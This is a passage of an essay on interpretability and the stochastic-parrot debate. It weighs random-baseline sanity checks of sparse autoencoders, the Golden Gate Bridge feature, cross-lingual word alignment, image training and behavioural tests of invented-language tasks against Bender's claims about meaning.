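Convincing features would be poor evidence of learned concepts if an autoencoder produced equally convincing ones from a network that had learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. They then had a language model label the features and, much as Anthropic had done, scored each label by how well it predicted the feature's activity.

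In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. This is probably because a random network still passes along information about which token it received. A feature that is active only on the word "bridge" is easy to label accurately, even if the network has learned nothing about bridges. When the team replaced each token's starting list with fresh noise every time the token occurred, the scores fell to roughly chance.

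Features in the random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues stress that they are not claiming autoencoders find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one.

Their result weakens any argument that relies on label scores, including Anthropic's comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons. It does little to weaken the cross-language evidence, because nothing in a random network would lead it to represent the Greek name of a bridge, its Chinese name and a photograph of it by the same direction. A random network also can't produce coherent text, so steering it can't make it write sensibly about a bridge.

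*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) adds a way to tell the two cases apart. Labels for features from a GPT-2 with random weights could also score highly, but those features did not reappear when researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start.

A later test poses a bigger problem for the claim that models use particular features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used fully trained language models but made the autoencoders partly random. In the most successful version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The labels for these features scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders.

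Another test edits facts by transferring features from, say, "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language Parisians speak. The partly random autoencoders did as well on this test too, scoring 0.73 against 0.72, so successful editing does not prove that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses.

The restriction is looser than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction learned in training. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B, the main model in these tests, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Learning the directions did help, since the editing score fell to 0.57–0.62 when they were completely frozen, compared with 0.72–0.74 for ordinary autoencoders.

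Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of them while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common features. The team describes its work as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

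Ordinary autoencoders do perform better on other measures. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of an image model, they reconstructed activations better than autoencoders with random directions and needed fewer active features (552 against 1,177 in one layer).

At the end of 2026, researchers still use sparse autoencoders widely, but the more careful ones treat a feature's label as a guess to be tested by intervention and against a random baseline. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study how models settle on an output language, and points out that experiments on features cannot test the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

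## Whether such features refute the thesis

The experiments on open models support a limited version of the argument's first three premises. Some features respond to the same subject in several languages, and changing some of them changes the output in ways that match their labels. To refute the stochastic-parrot thesis, the argument needs two further premises: that a system with such features has abstract concepts, and that the thesis denies this.

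### Whether the bridge feature is a concept

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that the Golden Gate Bridge feature works much like a human concept. They start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its aspects connect. In their view, a model has the most basic kind of understanding if a single internal state connects the many forms in which one thing appears. With more advanced kinds, the model links concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and finds the principles behind the facts.

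The bridge feature responds to inputs as different as the phrase "the colored bridge in SF", the bridge's name in Greek and a photograph of it. Beckmann and Queloz mention a feature for eyes that is active on the colon in ":)" and on lines of code that draw eyes. The bridge feature is also more specific than a feature for famous landmarks, which would respond to many of the same inputs.

Beckmann and Queloz then consider an objection. Predicting a complicated process well requires compressing it, and efficient compression requires internal variables that correlate with whatever drives the process. People write different things about the Golden Gate Bridge and the Brooklyn Bridge, so a good predictor of text will have a variable that separates the two. But that correlation doesn't make the variable about either bridge, just as the correlation between tree rings and past rainfall doesn't give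 a tree a concept of rain.

They answer that a representation must also help cause the model's behaviour, and that the model must use it in a way that explains why the model succeeds at its task. They take Anthropic's steering results as evidence for this.

This answer rules out correlations that the model doesn't use, but steering is weak evidence that the model exploits the bridge feature successfully. Setting the feature to ten times its normal maximum made the model's answers worse. Anthropic's ablations on the Kobe Bryant sentence are closer to what Beckmann and Queloz need, since they show which features helped produce a correct answer, but they concern other features. A sceptic could also accept that the model exploits the bridge feature but argue that the feature tracks mentions of the bridge, which are facts about text.

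Beckmann and Queloz's last criterion is that people can misapply a concept, as when someone calls a whale a fish. Some philosophers hold that a state can be in error if selection gave it the function of representing something, much as selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood. Training is a kind of selection, because it keeps whatever lowers the model's prediction error. On this view, the steered model misapplied its bridge concept when it said "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

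That example is not very convincing, because the researchers forced the error. A mistake the model made without interference would be better evidence. The appeal to selection also does not settle the sceptic's question, because training rewarded the model for predicting text. The feature's function could be to represent the bridge, or just to predict what people write after mentioning it.

Goldstein and Levinstein try to avoid relying on any one theory of representation by arguing that language models satisfy several. One theory requires internal states to carry information about the world, and another requires them to have the same structure as what they represent. Their main example is a model trained only on lists of Othello moves. A simple classifier could predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. A classifier might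 compute this from the list of moves even if the model did not represent the board, so researchers also edited the activations to see whether the model's moves changed to match.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider only theories that explain representation in terms of physical processes. Someone who thinks representation depends on conscious experience would reject premise 4 regardless of what the features do. Interpretability research can show that a model meets the conditions of a particular theory, but not that the theory is right.

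### Whether a description can be refuted

In a May 2026 post on Medium, Bender says that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not an empirical hypothesis. If she is right, looking for an experiment that refutes it makes little sense, and premise 5 is wrong to treat it as a hypothesis.

But a description can be inaccurate, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) both names language models and denies that their text is grounded in "any model of the world". On an ordinary reading, that denial is a factual claim about what is inside the system. The Othello model seems to be a counterexample, because its internal states track a board that was never in its input, although a 64-square board is a very small world.

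Bender could reply that "model of the world" has to be read using the 2020 paper's definition of meaning. A system trained only on text would then lack such a model because of how it was trained, regardless of what is found in its activations. This reading makes her position consistent but much less informative. It would no longer imply anything about a model's internal states or which tasks it will fail, and people who call a model a stochastic parrot usually mean to imply both.

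Critics have also described the thesis too narrowly, which makes it easier to refute. Beckmann and Queloz cite Bender's papers for the view that language models work like giant tables of how often word sequences occur. The 2021 definition mentions information about how word forms combine, but it does not limit this to counts of short sequences. A network that builds abstract features to predict which words come next also uses such information.

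The surface claim, read that broadly, would be true of any model trained on text and would no longer rule out internal states that represent what the words are about. Premise 5 depends on the narrower version, which many people hold.

### Learning translations from word forms

Another reply is that the features exist but the model learned them from word forms alone. Years before the Anthropic paper, researchers showed that this was possible using word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. An algorithm computes the vectors from how often words appear near one another, so the vector for "cat" ends up closer to the one for "dog" than to the one for "truck".

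Word vectors for different languages have a similar arrangement. The Spanish words for cat and dog are also close together, and both are far from the word for truck. If someone rotates the English points until they line up with the Spanish ones, many English words land next to their translations. With a dictionary of known pairs, in which xᵢ is an English vector and yᵢ is its Spanish counterpart, this means finding the rotation *W* that minimises

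|Wx₁ − y₁|² + |Wx₂ − y₂|² + |Wx₃ − y₃|² + …

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, found a way to do this without a dictionary. They trained a small network to tell rotated vectors of one language from the real vectors of the other, while adjusting *W* to make this as hard as possible. Once the network often failed to tell them apart, the two sets of vectors roughly overlapped. They then paired frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours, treated these pairs as a dictionary, and used the formula above to improve the rotation.

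Some words are close to almost everything and would turn up as the translation of many unrelated words. To correct for this, the team scored each candidate pair as

2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

where cos measures how similar two directions are, and *r* is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language.

This method found a correct English translation for 83.3% of Spanish test words, choosing from 200,000 candidates. The same approach with a dictionary of 5,000 words scored 82.9%. Accuracy was lower for less similar languages: 59.1% from Russian to English and 31.4% from Chinese to English. The vectors came from Wikipedia, and Conneau and colleagues suspect that the method worked so well partly because Wikipedia's word statistics are similar across languages.

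A language model could also learn shared features from translations in its training text. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) found that the training data of PaLM, a Google language model, incidentally included over 30 million translation pairs in at least 44 languages. In small-scale tests, removing such text substantially harmed translation, but the effect shrank as models grew.

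Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* by training models with and without the roughly 2% of text that came from documents mixing two languages. Without these documents, the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 22.3 to 9.8 for translation between English and French, German or Spanish. Adding back only the documents that contained translations raised it to 20.2. One model trained without mixed documents translated "kids" as "Familie", the German for "family".

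The models' internal representations of whole sentences hardly changed without the mixed documents. Shao and colleagues checked how often the closest match to a sentence in the other language was its translation. In a middle layer, this happened 93.7% of the time with the mixed documents and 92.5% without them. For single words, the rate fell from 68.7% to 55.1%. Models therefore seem to learn broad similarities of meaning across languages without seeing translations, but seem to need translations to match individual words precisely. All four languages use the Latin alphabet, so the results might be worse for English and Chinese.

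Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a model on text in nine languages, including Chinese and Japanese. They did not deliberately add translations, but a few remained in the text. Early in training, when asked to translate a word, the model mostly copied text from the prompt. It also made mistakes based on spelling, such as translating the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) as the French "irréparable". After about 11 billion tokens, it began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations. By the end of training it was still right only 32.1% of the time, but the surface claim describes its early behaviour much better than its later behaviour.

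A cleaner test would use models each trained on only one language. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"*, propose to train such models and check whether sparse autoencoders find matching features in them, but their abstract describes only the plan.

The meaning claim can be defended on the grounds that the features were learned from form. If word statistics can produce a feature shared by English and Greek, the sharing is not evidence that the feature connects to a real bridge. The octopus could likewise learn to match messages in two languages without ever seeing a coconut. This reply does not defend the surface claim, because it explains how a model could acquire internal states for what words are about. It also has no bearing on the intent claim.

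### The role of images

Claude 3 Sonnet learned from images as well as text, so its Golden Gate Bridge feature is weak evidence about what a model can learn from text alone. The feature may respond to photographs of the bridge because the model saw captioned pictures of it in training. In her May 2026 post, Bender concedes that models trained on images and text may meet the 2020 definition of meaning in a "thin" way.

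Bender and Koller's 2020 argument that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone covers only systems trained on text. Claude 3 Sonnet was also trained on images, so its features do not refute the argument, but Bender cannot use the argument to show that they lack meaning either. She would need a separate argument that the limited connection to the world that images provide is not enough for meaning.

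Training on images matters less as a confound for the multilingual results. Karne found the same overlap between languages in Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained only on text, as in the Gemma models, most of which also accept images. Features that respond to the same content in English and Russian can therefore develop without images.

There is also some evidence that a text-only model organises its concepts in much the same way as one that also processes images. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed, for each word, the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to output that word. They then used 1,446 words, excluding those they planned to test, to find a rotation from Llama's directions to those of Qwen3-VL, which processes images.

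Murphy and Brostow rotated Llama's direction for "elephant" minus "dog" and added it to Qwen3-VL's activations for a photograph of a dog. The model then answered that the picture showed an elephant. Because Qwen3-VL had learned from captioned images, they also tried 19 image classifiers trained without any text. A rotation fitted on just under 600 categories also worked on other categories. Adding a word's rotated direction raised the score of the matching category above almost all the others.

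A sceptic can point out that the researchers supplied hundreds of pairs of words and image categories to find the rotation, and that people had chosen the categories. Without such pairs, matching words to images is much harder than matching two languages. Every method tested in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) failed to do it. There has since been some progress. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment that at best matched all ten categories in a small set without any pairs. A classifier built this way identified 51.1% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

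Ramidi and Scharp accept that text and images produce similar arrangements of concepts, but they doubt that this reveals a fundamental structure of reality. The similarity could come from the methods that produce the representations, from how human brains work, or from conditions on Earth, since people photograph and write about the same things.

This evidence weakens the octopus argument without refuting it. The octopus may know enough about how words relate to each other that seeing a few labelled objects would let it work out what many other words refer to, but it has not seen any objects. Its internal states might already represent coconuts if representation requires only shared structure, though they do not under Bender and Koller's definition.

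Bender's post also warns against projecting our own understanding onto a model's output. The warning is fair for feature labels too, because people or other language models write them, and the failures in Serbian show that a sensible label can overstate what a feature does. It applies less to experiments such as the Kobe Bryant ablations, because the change in probability doesn't depend on how a reader interprets the answer.

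### Communicative intent

None of these results is direct evidence about whether a model has communicative intent. A feature can affect what a model writes without the model intending to communicate anything, as when Golden Gate Claude brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

To challenge the intent claim, researchers would need evidence that a model pursues stable goals in conversation and keeps track of what its reader knows. Goldstein and Levinstein are much less confident that language models have goals than that they have internal representations. They find that the models' behaviour in games suggests planning but is not decisive evidence of it.

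The original reason for claiming that language models lack communicative intent was that their training never included a listener. That reason is weaker for chatbots than it was for the models of 2021, because the raters in fine-tuning are a kind of audience. A model could still learn to produce answers they rate highly without intending to communicate.

### Tests of behaviour

Other researchers have tested the thesis using only models' answers. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models instructions for invented languages, but no examples. The correct output looked very unlike ordinary text. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen (with and without its reasoning mode), collecting 50 answers per task from each.

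One task tested whether models merely repeat unusual letter pairs from the prompt. When the prompt listed such pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, the listed pairs made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's median story. When the prompt presented the same list as parts of a new language and asked for a story in that language, they made up 57%. Llama, which had no fine-tuning, showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.

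In a harder task, models translated between two invented languages under about 15 rules. The ending "-qw" marked the past tense in one language and the future in the other, so copying it would give the wrong tense. All the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. In the hardest task, which required answers mostly in numbers and punctuation, the median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 out of 1 for Qwen in reasoning mode, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

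These results count against the narrow surface claim, since relying on common word patterns would often produce the wrong output. But the sharp drop on the hardest task shows that most of these models still depended heavily on familiar forms. Zimmerman and colleagues say they found evidence of abstraction, not of human-equivalent understanding.

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion using 52 physical concepts, such as gravity and buoyancy. GPT-4 identified 95% of the concepts from written definitions. In the harder test, models saw pairs of coloured grids that illustrated a concept, for example by showing an object falling, and had to choose the concept's name from four options. The best model was right 46.5% of the time on the main test set, compared with 89.5% for people and 25% for guessing. Unfamiliarity with grids did not seem to explain the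 low score, because GPT-4o correctly described the objects and changes in 86.7% of a sample of grid pairs.

The researchers concluded that the models had intrinsic deficiencies, but that now looks doubtful. They had based their grids on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on a later version of ARC, and later models have scored much higher. ARC asks a model to work out a rule and apply it, not to recognise gravity in a drawing, so these scores do not establish how current models would do on the physics test.
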